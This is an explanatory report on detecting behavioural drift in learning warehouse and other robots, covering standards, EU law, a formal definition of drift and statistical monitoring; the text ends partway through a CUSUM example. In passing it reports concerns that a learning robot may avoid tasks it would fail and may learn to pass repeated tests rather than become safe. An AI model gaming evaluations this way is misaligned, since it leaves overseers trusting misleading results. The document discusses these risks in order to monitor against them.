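# Monitoring Learning Robots for Behavioural Drift: IEEE Standards, Expert Guidance and Regulatory Duties

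## Learning robots, standards bodies and the laws that apply

A learning robot's control software changes through data gathered in use, either on the robot itself or through updates from its maker. With most industrial robots, by contrast, an engineer programs a sequence of motions, an assessor checks the installation, and the arm repeats the sequence behind a fence until somebody reprograms it. A learned controller is a large set of numerical weights, usually a neural network, which training adjusts until camera images and other sensor readings lead to useful movements. Retraining it on new data changes the weights and therefore the movements, sometimes in ways nobody was looking for.

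Anyone who vouches for a robot's safety is vouching for the version they examined. If the robot keeps training after it is sold, it may undergo behavioural drift, a lasting change from the behaviour its maker tested and accepted. Engineering associations and standards bodies have published advice on detecting, recording and responding to drift. Lawmakers, above all in the European Union, require makers to keep products traceable, reassess them after certain changes and monitor them in use. Much of the advice is voluntary, general or still in draft, and the law changed in July 2026.

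### Frozen, fleet-updated and self-adapting controllers

Plenty of robots carry a trained controller that has stopped training. The maker collects data, trains a network, tests it, copies it to every robot and leaves it alone. A robot with such a frozen controller is not a learning robot, but it is the natural comparison, since the weights it runs on the day of an accident are the weights the maker tested. (Frozen does not mean constant. A gripper pad wears smooth, or a supplier switches to glossy bags, and the same weights produce different movements.)

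Fleet updates replace the controller from time to time. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a cycle in which robots record what happens while running the current version, developers combine those recordings with older data to improve one shared controller, and the robots receive the new version and gather broader experience with it. A maker that works this way can test each new version before release, and every robot that takes the update runs the same weights. The update also carries over experience from other sites, so a robot in Leipzig may start handling boxes differently because of something that happened to robots in Łódź.

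The changes can be large. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) pooled the experience of 96 robots. Experts supervised the training of a starting controller, which then learned from the robots' own attempts while human operators reset the scene and marked each attempt as a success or a failure. On a phone-packaging task with several stages, the success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, with 120 trials of each, the final controllers succeeded between 93.3% and 99.2% of the time on robots that had contributed no training data. The success rate captures only one aspect of the change in behaviour. A mark of success or failure does not record how fast the arm swung or how close it came to someone's head, so training on such marks alone gives no particular reason to expect either to stay the same.

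In on-robot adaptation, the robot's own software adjusts its controller at the workplace, without going through the maker. Two robots that left the factory identical can then differ within days, and because there is no release date, nobody tests the new version unless the designers build in a check. Robo-COP, the research system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), retrains during deployment and has such a check. A language model uses the data so far to decide when training is worthwhile and selects up to four skills to improve. Work on the task pauses while the system fine-tunes a candidate from the original pretrained controller. The system then evaluates the candidate against the current controller over the next run of trials, and adopts it only if the evaluation is favourable. Its designers rejected a fixed training schedule, partly because an update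 can only add risk on tasks the robot already manages.

The adoption check covers only the weights. Robo-COP also keeps a memory of earlier attempts, which it uses in each new attempt and updates after every trial without any comparable test. So the robot's behaviour can change while its weights stay the same, and a maker who tracked only the version number of the weights would miss the change.

There seems to be no public count of how many robots on sale in 2026 learn in each of these ways, and companies describe their methods loosely. Nomagic, a warehouse-robotics firm in Warsaw, uses a vision-language-action model, a single network that turns images and plain-language instructions into movements. In *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026), the firm says the model is running at paying customers' sites and that robot-caused calls for human help fell by about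 half. This establishes that learned controllers are in commercial service, but not how often the firm replaces them.

Walden Robotics spun out of Toyota Research Institute in January 2026. Its robots have worked full production shifts alongside people since May, and its co-founder Adrien Gaidon speaks of machines that "continuously learn from deployment" (Stevens, 2026, *Data centers to factory floors*). That phrase could mean either central retraining or robots that adapt on the spot. The German firm Sereact offers clearer evidence of fleet learning. With Nvidia and Nebius, it has announced a closed training loop for Cortex, the "robot brain" in machines that handle Zalando's returned clothing at CEVA Logistics sites (Holloway, 2026, *Sereact, Nvidia, Nebius build closed training loop for robot brain*).

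Frozen controllers with occasional software updates are therefore probably still the norm. Retraining on fleet data is already used at commercial sites. Robots that update their own weights on a customer's premises seem, for now, to be limited to research.

### A warehouse robot

One example is a warehouse robot with one arm on a wheeled base. It drives between shelves, picks garments and small boxes into crates, and shares the aisles with human pickers. One learned component chooses how to grasp an object and another steers. Each week the maker pools recordings from its whole fleet, retrains both components and sends the new versions to every customer overnight. A laser scanner with fixed, conventional software stops the robot when a person comes too near. Stopping for a person is a safety function because it reduces a risk and its failure would increase that risk.

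The maker does not plan to change the scanner. Suppose, though, that the latest steering component was trained on data in which cutting close round the shelf ends saved time. The robot now takes corners more tightly, meets people at shorter range and depends on the scanner more often than the original tests assumed. Nothing has broken, and the site manager may well be pleased because picks per hour have gone up.

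Sereact's machines are the nearest real counterpart, though they have two arms rather than one. *Sereact's two-armed robots start sorting Zalando returns in Europe* (Popa, 2026) reports that they went live in Germany and Poland in October 2026. Sereact's chief executive calls returns the hardest manipulation problem in fashion logistics, which helps explain why a firm in that business would want its robots' data back. The weekly interval in the example is an assumption, but at that pace a maker could hardly repeat a months-long safety assessment for every update.

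### Who writes the guidance, and how much force it has

IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association. Its standards arm, the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), publishes documents on subjects ranging from Wi-Fi to the format of robots' maps. ISO and IEC are international bodies whose members are national standards organisations. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers most other subjects, including robot safety. CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts and, unlike IEEE, can produce harmonised standards for EU product law. The law sets broad essential requirements, and harmonised standards supply most of the technical detail, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's agency for safety at work. A maker that follows a harmonised standard can gain a presumption of conformity, the legal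 assumption that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. An IEEE document may influence a harmonised standard, but it does not automatically become one.

None of these bodies works fast enough to keep pace with robots that are updated weekly. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article from Novanta, a supplier to the robot industry, says that ISO's committee on a safety standard for humanoid robots began work in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. The stages are a first draft, committee review, a wider round of comment and voting, and then publication.

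IEEE uses "standard" both for a group of document types and for the strictest type in that group. In the narrow sense, IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* defines a standard as a document with mandatory requirements, which normally use the verb "shall". A recommended practice presents procedures that IEEE prefers and uses "should". A guide suggests alternative approaches to good practice without clearly recommending one over another. IEEE can issue any of these as a trial-use document, which stays in effect for at most three years.

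IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* includes standards, recommended practices and guides. IEEE 2846-2022, on the assumptions behind safety models for automated driving, is a standard. IEEE 2841-2022, on evaluating deep learning, is a recommended practice, and IEEE 2894-2024, on explainable AI, is a guide.

IEEE's style rules, in the chapter *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, use "shall" for mandatory requirements, meaning those a user must meet to conform to the standard. A robot maker that never claims conformity has no duty to meet them unless a statute or contract requires it.

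A draft project carries even less weight. To start one, a committee files a Project Authorization Request, or PAR. Under the same *Standards Board Operations Manual*, the committee has four years to finish once IEEE SA's board approves the PAR, and it can request extensions. A project that misses its deadline without an extension faces withdrawal. The letter P before a number marks a project, as in P2817, the *Guide for Verification of Autonomous Systems*, which is listed in IEEE SA's portfolio. Its text can change until it has passed the ballot, the public review and the board's approval, and even then it would be a guide, the least prescriptive of the three types. Few outsiders can read such drafts. IEEE SA entitles working group members to a free copy and lets some other participants in the project have one.

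Study group reports are outside this ladder. IEEE PES PSRC's *“Standards” Word Usage*, written for newcomers to a committee of IEEE's Power & Energy Society, defines a report as anything engineers write without an authorised project. Some study groups exist only to decide whether a project should start and to fill in the PAR form, while others have a wider brief. IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society gave its humanoid study group a year to survey existing standards, find the gaps and potential roadblocks, and draw up a roadmap, according to ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots, Standards Needs* (2024).

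The result was a 95-page report, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), with fourteen other contributors. Prather and Keller present it as findings and recommendations rather than final answers. They propose that ISO set safety thresholds, IEEE work on performance metrics, and ASTM International, another standards developer, lead on test methods. A robot maker can learn a good deal from the report, but it contains no requirements to conform to. When an IEEE standards committee makes a public statement to an outside body, IEEE SA requires it to say that the views are the committee's alone. The phrase "IEEE recommends" is accurate for an approved recommended practice but not for a study group's report.

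### Which EU law covers which robot

The main law for the warehouse robot is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It defines machinery broadly, essentially as a set of parts with a drive system, at least one of which moves, joined for a specific application. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive that governs new machines until then. EU-OSHA notes that, as a regulation, it binds makers directly, without national laws to put it into effect.

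The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies alongside the product laws. It sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first group is systems with a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification. Duties for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. The second group is AI systems that are products covered by a law listed in Annex I, or safety components of such products, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Duties for these systems apply from 2 August 2028.

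In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk regime and left the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

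| Robot | Main EU product law | AI Act high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial and warehouse robots | Machinery Regulation from 20 January 2027; Directive 2006/42/EC until then | Not directly; matching machinery requirements to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Medical robots | Medical devices Regulation (EU) 2017/745 | Directly, from 2 August 2028, if the AI is high-risk |
| Domestic robots | Directive 2014/35/EU or 2014/53/EU for many household appliances; otherwise the Machinery Regulation | Depends on the product law |
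| Any robot whose AI has an Annex III use | As above | Directly, from 2 December 2027 |

The last row can also apply to a warehouse robot. If the maker added remote biometric identification of the people in the aisles, that system would fall under the AI Act through Annex III, however the Act treats machinery.

It is not always clear whether the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers domestic robots. The Regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, to the extent that they fall under Directive 2014/35/EU on low-voltage equipment or Directive 2014/53/EU on radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is clearly a household appliance, but a general-purpose humanoid that folds laundry and carries shopping is harder to classify, and the Regulation does not define "household appliance". The Regulation also excludes machinery specially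 built for research and for temporary use in laboratories, so an experimental learning robot can be exempt while its commercial version is covered.

The AI Act still applies directly to medical robots, but the European Commission can limit the Act's duties where a product law has equivalent rules. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

Whether the warehouse robot's learned software counts as high-risk depends on the definition of "safety component", which the July 2026 amendments changed. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. Software intended solely for efficiency, automation or convenience does not fulfil a safety function merely because it runs inside a regulated product. The scanner is there to protect people, but it contains no AI. The steering component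 is intended to save time, but it arguably meets the second part of the definition because a malfunction could drive a heavy machine into a picker. It is less clear whether the grasping component qualifies, which may depend on what the robot lifts and whether the load could fall on someone.

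## What counts as behavioural drift

If an update teaches a warehouse robot to take corners more tightly, it passes closer to the pickers than before. The same might happen if the software stayed unchanged and the site manager moved the shelves. A definition of drift should cover both cases, because the robot comes just as close to people in each. It should also let an engineer tell them apart, because a change in the software may call for a different controller, while a change in the shelving may call for a different floor plan.

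### A lasting distance from the baseline

Let *s* stand for a situation the robot meets, including the condition of its own hardware, and *a* for what it then does. πₜ(a | s) is the probability that the controller running at time *t* produces action *a* in situation *s*, and dₜ(s) is how often that situation comes up, as a share of all situations. What an onlooker can observe, Bₜ, depends on both:

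Bₜ(a) = Σₛ dₜ(s) · πₜ(a | s)

In other words, take the probability of an action in each situation, weight it by how common the situation is, and add up.

Suppose a fifth of the corners the robot takes are blind and the rest are open. The accepted controller cuts close on 30% of blind corners and 5% of open ones, or 10% overall. If the site manager then rearranges the shelves so that 60% of the corners it takes are blind, the same controller cuts 20% of corners close. An update that raised the rates to 60% at blind corners and 10% at open ones would also produce 20% in the old layout. Footage from a camera over the aisles would show the same doubling in both cases. To separate the causes, an engineer can run the current controller on the old mix of corners. It will cut 10% of them close if only the shelves moved and 20% if only the controller changed. If both changed, the robot cuts 40% of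 corners close in the new layout, rather than the 30% expected from adding the two increases, because the update raised the rate most at blind corners, which the new layout made more common.

The baseline, B₀, is the same quantity recorded for the accepted version. The robot has drifted if its behaviour moves further from the baseline than a stated tolerance, ε, and stays there for at least a stated period, L:

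D(Bₜ, B₀) > ε, throughout a period of length L or longer

For a single percentage, the distance D can be plain subtraction. With ε at five percentage points, the new shelves and the new controller both produce drift, provided the change lasts. Deciding from a few noisy days of records whether drift has happened takes a statistical test, but the definition does not depend on which test is used. The maker has to fix ε and L before looking at the data, because otherwise it could choose values that exclude any drift it finds. L also has to fit the update cycle. If L is a month, a bad version that is replaced by a good one after six days never counts as drift.

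Overall figures can hide a change. If an update stopped the robot cutting open corners altogether but raised the rate at blind ones to 50%, the total would still be 10%. So the maker needs a separate baseline and tolerance for each kind of situation in which someone could get hurt. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, found a similar effect when they retrained learned driving planners (the software that chooses a car's path) and tested them in simulation. In one run the planner's average score fell from 0.528 to 0.454, a drop too small to distinguish from no change on the scenarios they used. But the retrained planner failed nine of the 32 scenarios the original had passed, and passed five that the original had failed.

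"Controller" here means everything that turns a situation into a movement. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha et al., 2026) describes a self-improving robot by five components: its policy (which picks actions), perception, memory, workflow and body. A change in any of the first four can alter πₜ, as the memory updates in Robo-COP do. The paper also includes the body in the robot's state, but the notation above puts the hardware's condition into *s* so that a worn part does not look like a software change.

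### Which baseline, and which situations

Comparing each version of a robot only with the one before it can miss large changes that build up gradually. Suppose the tolerance for passing distance is five centimetres and each weekly update brings the robot two centimetres closer to people. Every update passes, but after ten weeks the robot is 20 centimetres closer. *RIFAR* (2026), a study of robots that learn one task after another, uses "behavioral drift" to mean change from the base model for the early tasks and change between consecutive models for the later ones. Comparing consecutive models can measure what the latest task added, but it cannot show how far the robot's behaviour has changed from the version somebody accepted.

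In the planner experiments, the choice of reference point affected whether a loss was detected. A standard measure of forgetting compares a model's final performance on a task with its performance just after learning that task. Li and colleagues found that this measure showed no detectable loss for one of the two planners, although that planner had become worse than the deployed version. Most of the loss was already present when the planner had just learned each group of scenarios, so the reference point included it.

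A maker can decide that the new behaviour is better, test it and adopt it as the new baseline, but it should record that decision. If the baseline moves automatically with each release, the maker adopts new behaviour without anyone having decided that it is better.

The two factors in the formula are also less independent than they look, because the robot's actions help determine which situations it meets next. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), which tests household-style assistance that acts before the user asks, reports that the distribution of situations shifts once the robot acts on its predictions instead of only making them. A warehouse robot that corners tightly will more often end up half a metre from a startled picker, a situation that may be rare in the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues point to a subtler version, in which a robot with some choice over its tasks raises its success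 rate by avoiding those it is likely to fail.

### Neighbouring terms

Machine learning has a similar decomposition, and the resemblance causes confusion. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) splits the probability of an input X and its correct label y into P(X) · P(y | X), and either factor can change over time. According to *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023), a change in P(X) is usually called data drift or virtual drift, and a change in P(y | X) is usually called concept drift or real drift. The paper also uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the process that generates the data.

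The formula for behaviour contains the robot's action where those formulas contain the correct answer, which depends on the world. Data drift can therefore leave behaviour unchanged, as when more glossy bags arrive and the robot grasps them just as it grasps matt ones. A retrained robot can also behave differently when the warehouse and its stock have not changed.

| Term | What changes | Warehouse example | Is it behavioural drift? |
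|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | How often situations occur | More glossy bags arrive | A possible cause |
| Concept drift | The right action in a given situation | The same-looking bag now comes in slipperier film | A possible cause; a robot that carries on as before has failed to adapt, but has not necessarily drifted |
| Forgetting | A skill the robot once had | After training on coats, it drops more small boxes | Yes, if it falls far enough below the accepted level |
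| Sensor miscalibration | Readings of an unchanged scene | A knocked camera places shelves three centimetres too far left | A possible cause |
| Mechanical wear | The robot's body | A gripper pad wears smooth | A possible cause |
| One-off fault | A single event | A loose cable freezes the arm once | No, however serious |

Forgetting needs a separate measure. Nguyen and colleagues define it as the gap between a robot's best past competence at a skill and its current competence, averaged over all the skills it had mastered. A robot that packed boxes correctly 90% of the time at acceptance, 97% in spring and 92% today has forgotten five percentage points on that skill, although it still performs better than its baseline. They argue that some forgetting is necessary, since a robot should discard outdated knowledge of its body or surroundings, but that it must not lose skills on which safety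 depends.

Official terms mostly link drift to changes in the environment. Recommendation Q.4081 from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, treats data drift and concept drift as causes of model degradation, meaning a decline in accuracy or decision quality. ISO and IEC's technical report on AI in safety-related systems, TR 5469:2024, puts both under "issues related to environmental changes", according to the contents list published by Standards Australia. Neither description fits a robot that is performing better in stable surroundings but passing closer to people. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, found that common terminology for monitoring deployed AI was only "nascent" and listed drift detection among the open challenges.

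The closest published match to the definition used here is in *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a design framework for humanoid robots. It describes evaluating behavioural drift as watching for changes in a robot's actions, its interactions with people and the outcomes of its decisions over long deployments. Signs of drift include departures from expected motion, more frequent human intervention, and changes in how confident the robot is or how often it refuses a task. Liu and colleagues stress that drift can also start outside the learned model, from miscalibrated sensors, worn hardware, heat or deteriorating surroundings. This supports defining drift by what the robot does and looking for the cause afterwards. However, the framework only lists what to track and leaves the thresholds to the robot's operator.

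### Five cases

After the shelves are rearranged, the frequency of close cornering doubles and stays doubled, so the robot has drifted even though its controller's weights are unchanged. This could cause harm because the pickers now have less room and the new layout may lie outside the validated limits, so it is not enough to call the change data drift, as some engineers would. A different layout could equally have made the robot safer. The site manager knows the shelves moved but may not connect that with the cornering, and the maker's version records show no change. The pickers are best placed to notice, along with anyone at the maker who compares recorded clearances site by site.

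Suppose the maker compresses the controller to run on a cheaper chip, and the robot's movements stay within tolerance in every kind of situation. There is no drift, even if every weight is different. No harm has been measured, and only the maker, who has the release log, would know about the change, though the new software may still matter legally. The hard part is establishing that the behaviour is the same. Li and colleagues tested planners "open loop", by comparing the planned path with the one a human driver took, and "closed loop", by letting the planner drive in simulation, where its actions affect what happens next. For one planner, the retrained version had lower open-loop error than the deployed version in six of twelve runs, but its closed-loop scores were lower in all twelve. A maker who only replays old recordings through the compressed controller and compares the outputs could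 miss such a difference.

A robot that works faster by passing closer to people has drifted because its controller changed. This is the most worrying of the five cases, since it improves the usual business measures and a monitoring system built to catch falling accuracy would miss it. The change is harmful even if the robot touches nobody, because the pickers have less margin for a stumble. They will probably notice first, perhaps as a vague sense that the machine has become pushy. The maker could detect the change from recorded passing distances or a rise in scanner stops.

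The worn gripper is harder to spot because the controller learns to squeeze harder as the pad loses its grip, so the proportion of garments that reach the crate barely changes. The drift is visible in the grip force but not in the success rate. The extra force can crush goods or injure a trapped finger, and it postpones the repair until the pad fails. If a fleet pools its data, robots with fresh pads could also learn to squeeze harder.

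A technician who inspected the pad would see the problem at once, as would an engineer who plotted motor current over several months. A simulation might not help, because a simulated gripper with a new pad would give a misleading answer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a safety check is only as reliable as the model of the body it uses. Choosing the remedy is also difficult. Liu and colleagues list model updates, failing sensors, wear, changed surroundings and changed user behaviour as causes that can interact, and caution that without good logs an operator may retrain a model unnecessarily or roll it back unsafely. Here, rolling back to the old controller would restore the gentle grip but leave the bad pad in place, so the robot would start dropping things.

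Finally, workers adapt to robots. Pickers who learn that the machine always stops may begin to walk out in front of it. The controller is unchanged, but the robot brakes far more often, and if the increase exceeds the tolerance and persists, the robot has drifted. Other pickers may learn to step into a shelf bay whenever the robot approaches. Its movements may then look the same as before, or smoother, so by the definition there is no drift, even though people are now doing some of the work of avoiding a collision. Both habits are risky because workers expect the robot to behave as the current version does, and the next version may not. A shift leader could see these habits by standing in the aisle for half an hour. To detect them, the maker would have to record where people go as well as what the robot does, which raises privacy questions.

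### Judging the trajectory

Product testing traditionally concentrates on one examination before release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that this cannot work for a system that keeps learning, and that evaluators should study how its behaviour changes over time. They write mainly about general-purpose AI, such as chatbots with memory, so it is worth checking how much of their argument applies to robots.

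A system's output depends on its input and on its internal state, which includes its weights and memories. A frozen system keeps the state that evaluators tested. In a learning system, experience changes that state without any deliberate step by the developer, and copies with different experiences diverge. Learning one thing can also unintentionally erode another skill or weaken a safeguard. A test at release therefore gives little evidence about how the system will behave after further learning. Testing after every change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible when each copy adapts often and to its own user.

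They propose instead that evaluators put the system through long simulated histories before release, pausing its learning at intervals to test it and map the behaviours it can develop. A second model, trained on the records, then forecasts how a deployed copy's behaviour will change. For the warehouse robot, the simulations might cover a year of updates under different mixes of stock, layouts and staff.

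There is some evidence that the order of training affects the resulting behaviour. Li and colleagues retrained one planner on seven groups of scenarios, adjusting only small added modules, and then repeated the process with the groups in reverse order. The final driving scores were 0.318 in one order and 0.776 in the other, compared with 0.823 for the deployed version. When they mixed stored examples from earlier groups into the training, the scores were 0.828 and 0.786. Order can therefore have a severe effect, though a fairly simple precaution removed most of it in this case. The study used simulated cars, and the size of the effect in warehouse robots is unknown.

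An engineer might reply that none of this is needed if the maker freezes and tests each version before releasing it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues for the trajectory view but accepts that a frozen model's evaluation stays valid until the next update, when evaluators can test again. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede more, because their main concern excludes new versions released by a developer and they accept that a system with well-defined tasks can be tested comprehensively after each learning step. The warehouse robot has a short list of tasks and one controller for the whole fleet, so testing all 52 versions a year would be a lot of work but possible.

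For robots of this kind, the objection is largely right about the software but weaker about behaviour, because re-testing holds πₜ fixed and does not control dₜ. Between releases, shelves move, pads wear and pickers change their habits, so the behaviour of a frozen version can still drift. Weekly tests will also be poor at catching rare events. Re-testing frozen versions is enough only if each is compared with the accepted baseline, in closed loop and situation by situation, and if somebody also watches the robots at work. Forecasting the fleet's whole future would also be useful, but hardly essential.

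The objection mostly fails for on-robot adaptation, which has no releases to test. A robot can pass inspections in January and December but behave dangerously in June. One measure proposed by Nguyen and colleagues would expose this, because it records the share of update steps at which the robot was outside its permitted region. A robot that strayed at three steps out of 50 would score 6%, however well it did at the end. If the robot keeps learning during repeated tests, it may also learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises this problem for language models. It also proposes "drift bounds", a maximum measurable distance from the evaluated state, with automatic re-evaluation when a system exceeds it. This is close to the tolerance ε, though nobody has yet worked out in detail how to set such bounds.

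Forecasting may not fill the gap either. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a learning system could be chaotic, so that tiny differences in experience lead to very different behaviour, or could have several stable patterns of behaviour of which the simulations reveal only one. Simulations can prove that a danger exists with a single bad run, but they can't rule it out, however many runs go well. They suggest building systems that limit how much experience accumulates before prediction becomes unreliable, and that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track its direction. A robot built that way would learn in bounded stages with a check between them, much like the frozen versions the engineer originally wanted.

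## How drift can be detected

Drift is a lasting change in behaviour that exceeds a tolerance. If a robot passes people at 80 centimetres on Monday and 76 on Tuesday, it may have changed, or Tuesday may have been busier. To detect drift, a maker needs measurements that bear on safety, a record of those measurements for the accepted version, and a rule for telling a real change from ordinary variation. Factory statisticians have had such rules since the 1920s, and the rules transfer to robots fairly well. Research on learned controllers is newer and mostly focuses on predicting whether a robot is about to fail at its current task, which is a different problem.

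### What to measure

The most useful signals are usually those most directly related to a possible injury. For a robot that shares aisles with pickers, that signal is separation distance, the gap between the robot and the nearest person. The laser scanner already measures it, so the software only has to store the closest approach at each encounter and the type of location. For the gripper, the signal is contact force, which engineers can estimate from motor current. They could also use force measurements to detect a worn gripper pad, which may not affect the success rate.

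Protective stops, in which the scanner halts the robot because someone is too close, are easy to count, but the cause of a rise can be unclear. The robot may be taking corners too tightly, pickers may have started walking out in front of it, or the site may have taken on more staff. A rate per hundred encounters is more informative than a daily total. Human interventions are also hard to interpret, because they become rarer both when the robot improves and when staff stop reporting problems and move the box themselves.

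A monitor needs to flag tasks that take unusually little time as well as those that take unusually long. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots and other physical AI systems, lists prolonged tasks among the signs that safety margins may be shrinking, along with repeated replanning, rising uncertainty, declining grasp quality and more frequent interventions. Prolonged tasks fit a robot that is getting worse at its job, but a robot that cuts corners gets faster, so an alarm set only for slow tasks would miss it.

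Model uncertainty is the hardest signal to interpret in a learning robot, because retraining changes the controller that produces it. Many learned controllers can output a figure for their own uncertainty, or an engineer can compute one from how much several proposed movements differ. If that figure falls after an update, the new version may be more competent, or it may only be reporting less uncertainty. It is safer to measure drift with a tool that stays fixed while the robot changes. *VANE* (2026), a study of robot controllers that keep training during use, compared camera images from different test sets by passing every frame through one fixed version of the controller that had not adapted.

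### Specifying a monitor

An alarm is of little use if nobody knows what to do about it, or if it comes too late for a safe response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* therefore asks designers to write down five things for each condition they monitor. For the warehouse robot, two entries might look like this (the figures are only illustrative):

| | Passing distance | Grip force |
|---|---|---|
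| Assumption | At blind corners the robot passes people no more than 5 cm closer than the accepted version did | The gripper squeezes garments no more than 10% harder than the accepted version did |
| Signal and update rate | Closest approach from the scanner, averaged once a day | Motor current during grasps, averaged once a day |
| Decision rule | A running total of daily deviations passes a fixed limit | The same |
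| Response and deadline | Lower the cornering speed within an hour; find the cause within two working days | Inspect the pad before the next shift |
| Person responsible | The maker's safety engineer on duty | The site's maintenance lead |

The survey is academic work and is not binding, but its format is easy to adopt and makes omissions obvious. A dashboard with a red light often has only a signal and perhaps a threshold. The right response depends on what the robot can safely do at that moment, because suddenly stopping some machines is itself dangerous.

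Monitors can also fail, and the survey mentions incomplete coverage, stale information, wrong thresholds, service interruptions and alert overload. It recommends that local protection stay available when a remote service goes down. In the warehouse, this means the scanner must work without the maker's server. A drift monitor that updates once a day cannot protect a picker who steps into the aisle. It can only show, over days, that the robot is relying on the scanner more than it used to.

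### Recording the baseline

To record a baseline, the maker runs the accepted version at the real site and stores the signals it will monitor later, separately for each kind of situation. Ideally, each robot has its own baseline, because even robots of the same model can vary in hardware, calibration and execution, as *Learning from Fleet Experience* notes.

Fleet averages can mislead for the same reason. *Physical AI* (2026) discusses a fleet of robots that handle laboratory vials and receive a new controller for opening caps. The fleet's average may improve while robots with one gripper revision get worse. In this example, the acceptance criteria are set before the rollout and cover contact loads, temperature, interventions and recovery time as well as whether the cap came off. Recovery time matters because a controller that succeeds more often can still be worse in service if each failure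 takes longer to fix.

The right length for the baseline period depends partly on how precise the baseline needs to be. If a robot's daily average varies with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and the days are independent, the mean of seven days has a typical error of about 1.5 cm and the mean of 60 days about 0.5 cm. A maker that releases a new controller every week can get 60 days of data on the accepted version only by withholding updates from a new site for two months, which customers may dislike. With a shorter baseline, though, the maker may later mistake measurement error for drift or miss real drift.

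### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of measurements could plausibly have come from the same source. Suppose the robot's average closest approach at blind corners was 84, 83, 82, 81 and 78 cm on five baseline days, and 80, 79, 77, 76 and 75 cm on five recent days. The means are 81.6 and 77.4 cm, a difference of 4.2 cm.

If nothing had changed, any five of the ten values would be equally likely to be the recent ones. Of the 252 ways to choose five values from ten, only four give a mean of 77.4 cm or less, so chance alone would produce a recent mean that low about 1.6% of the time. Statisticians call this a permutation test. With more data, a computer tries several thousand random shuffles instead of listing every possibility.

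A comparison of means misses some changes. If the robot passed closer to people on half its trips and gave them more room on the other half, the mean might not move at all. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares whole distributions and can handle several signals at once:

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are baseline measurements, y and y′ are recent ones, and k measures similarity, equalling 1 for identical measurements and approaching 0 for very different ones. A common choice is k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how far apart two measurements must be to count as different. If nothing has changed, baseline measurements resemble recent ones about as much as they resemble each other, and the terms nearly cancel. If the distributions differ, the last term shrinks and the MMD grows. Shuffling the labels, as before, shows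 how large the MMD would be by chance.

*VANE* used MMD to measure how far two sets of test images lay from a robot's training images. It set σ from the median distance between pairs of reference images and kept it fixed. It estimated uncertainty by resampling whole episodes, rather than individual frames, 500 times. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so treating them as independent would make the result look far more certain than it is. For the warehouse robot, the equivalent is to shuffle whole days rather than single encounters.

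The study also states that its measure does not capture what the robot's actions mean, how its body moves or how hard the task is once the robot is acting. MMD computed on camera images can reveal a change in the situations a robot meets, such as an increase in glossy bags. To find behavioural drift, the maker has to apply MMD to distances, forces and times.

A statistically significant change can also be too small to count as drift. The 4.2 cm change above is probably real, but it lies within the five-centimetre tolerance. With thousands of encounters, a test could detect a change of a few millimetres, which is too small to matter. Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the maker tests six signals on each of 200 robots every week and accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm in each test, it should expect 12 false alarms a week. The two-sample test is therefore better suited to a planned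 question, such as whether Tuesday's update changed anything, than to continuous monitoring.

### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, dates from 1954 and was designed for continuous monitoring. It keeps a running total of deviations from the baseline:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) exceeds h

The term z(t) is the day's distance from the baseline mean in standard deviations, with the sign chosen so that positive values are the worrying ones. The constant k (unrelated to the similarity function above) is an allowance that the formula subtracts every day. If the robot has not changed, z averages zero, so subtracting k tends to lower the total. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of good days can't offset later bad ones. If the robot has shifted by one standard deviation and k is 0.5, the total rises by half a unit a day on average and passes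 h = 5 after about ten days.

Suppose the baseline mean at blind corners is 80 cm, with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and that from day 4 a new steering component takes the robot about 4 cm closer to people:

| Day | Closest approach (cm) | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 77 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 81 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 78 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 73 | 1.75 | 2.00 |
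| 7 | 76 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 8 | 79 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
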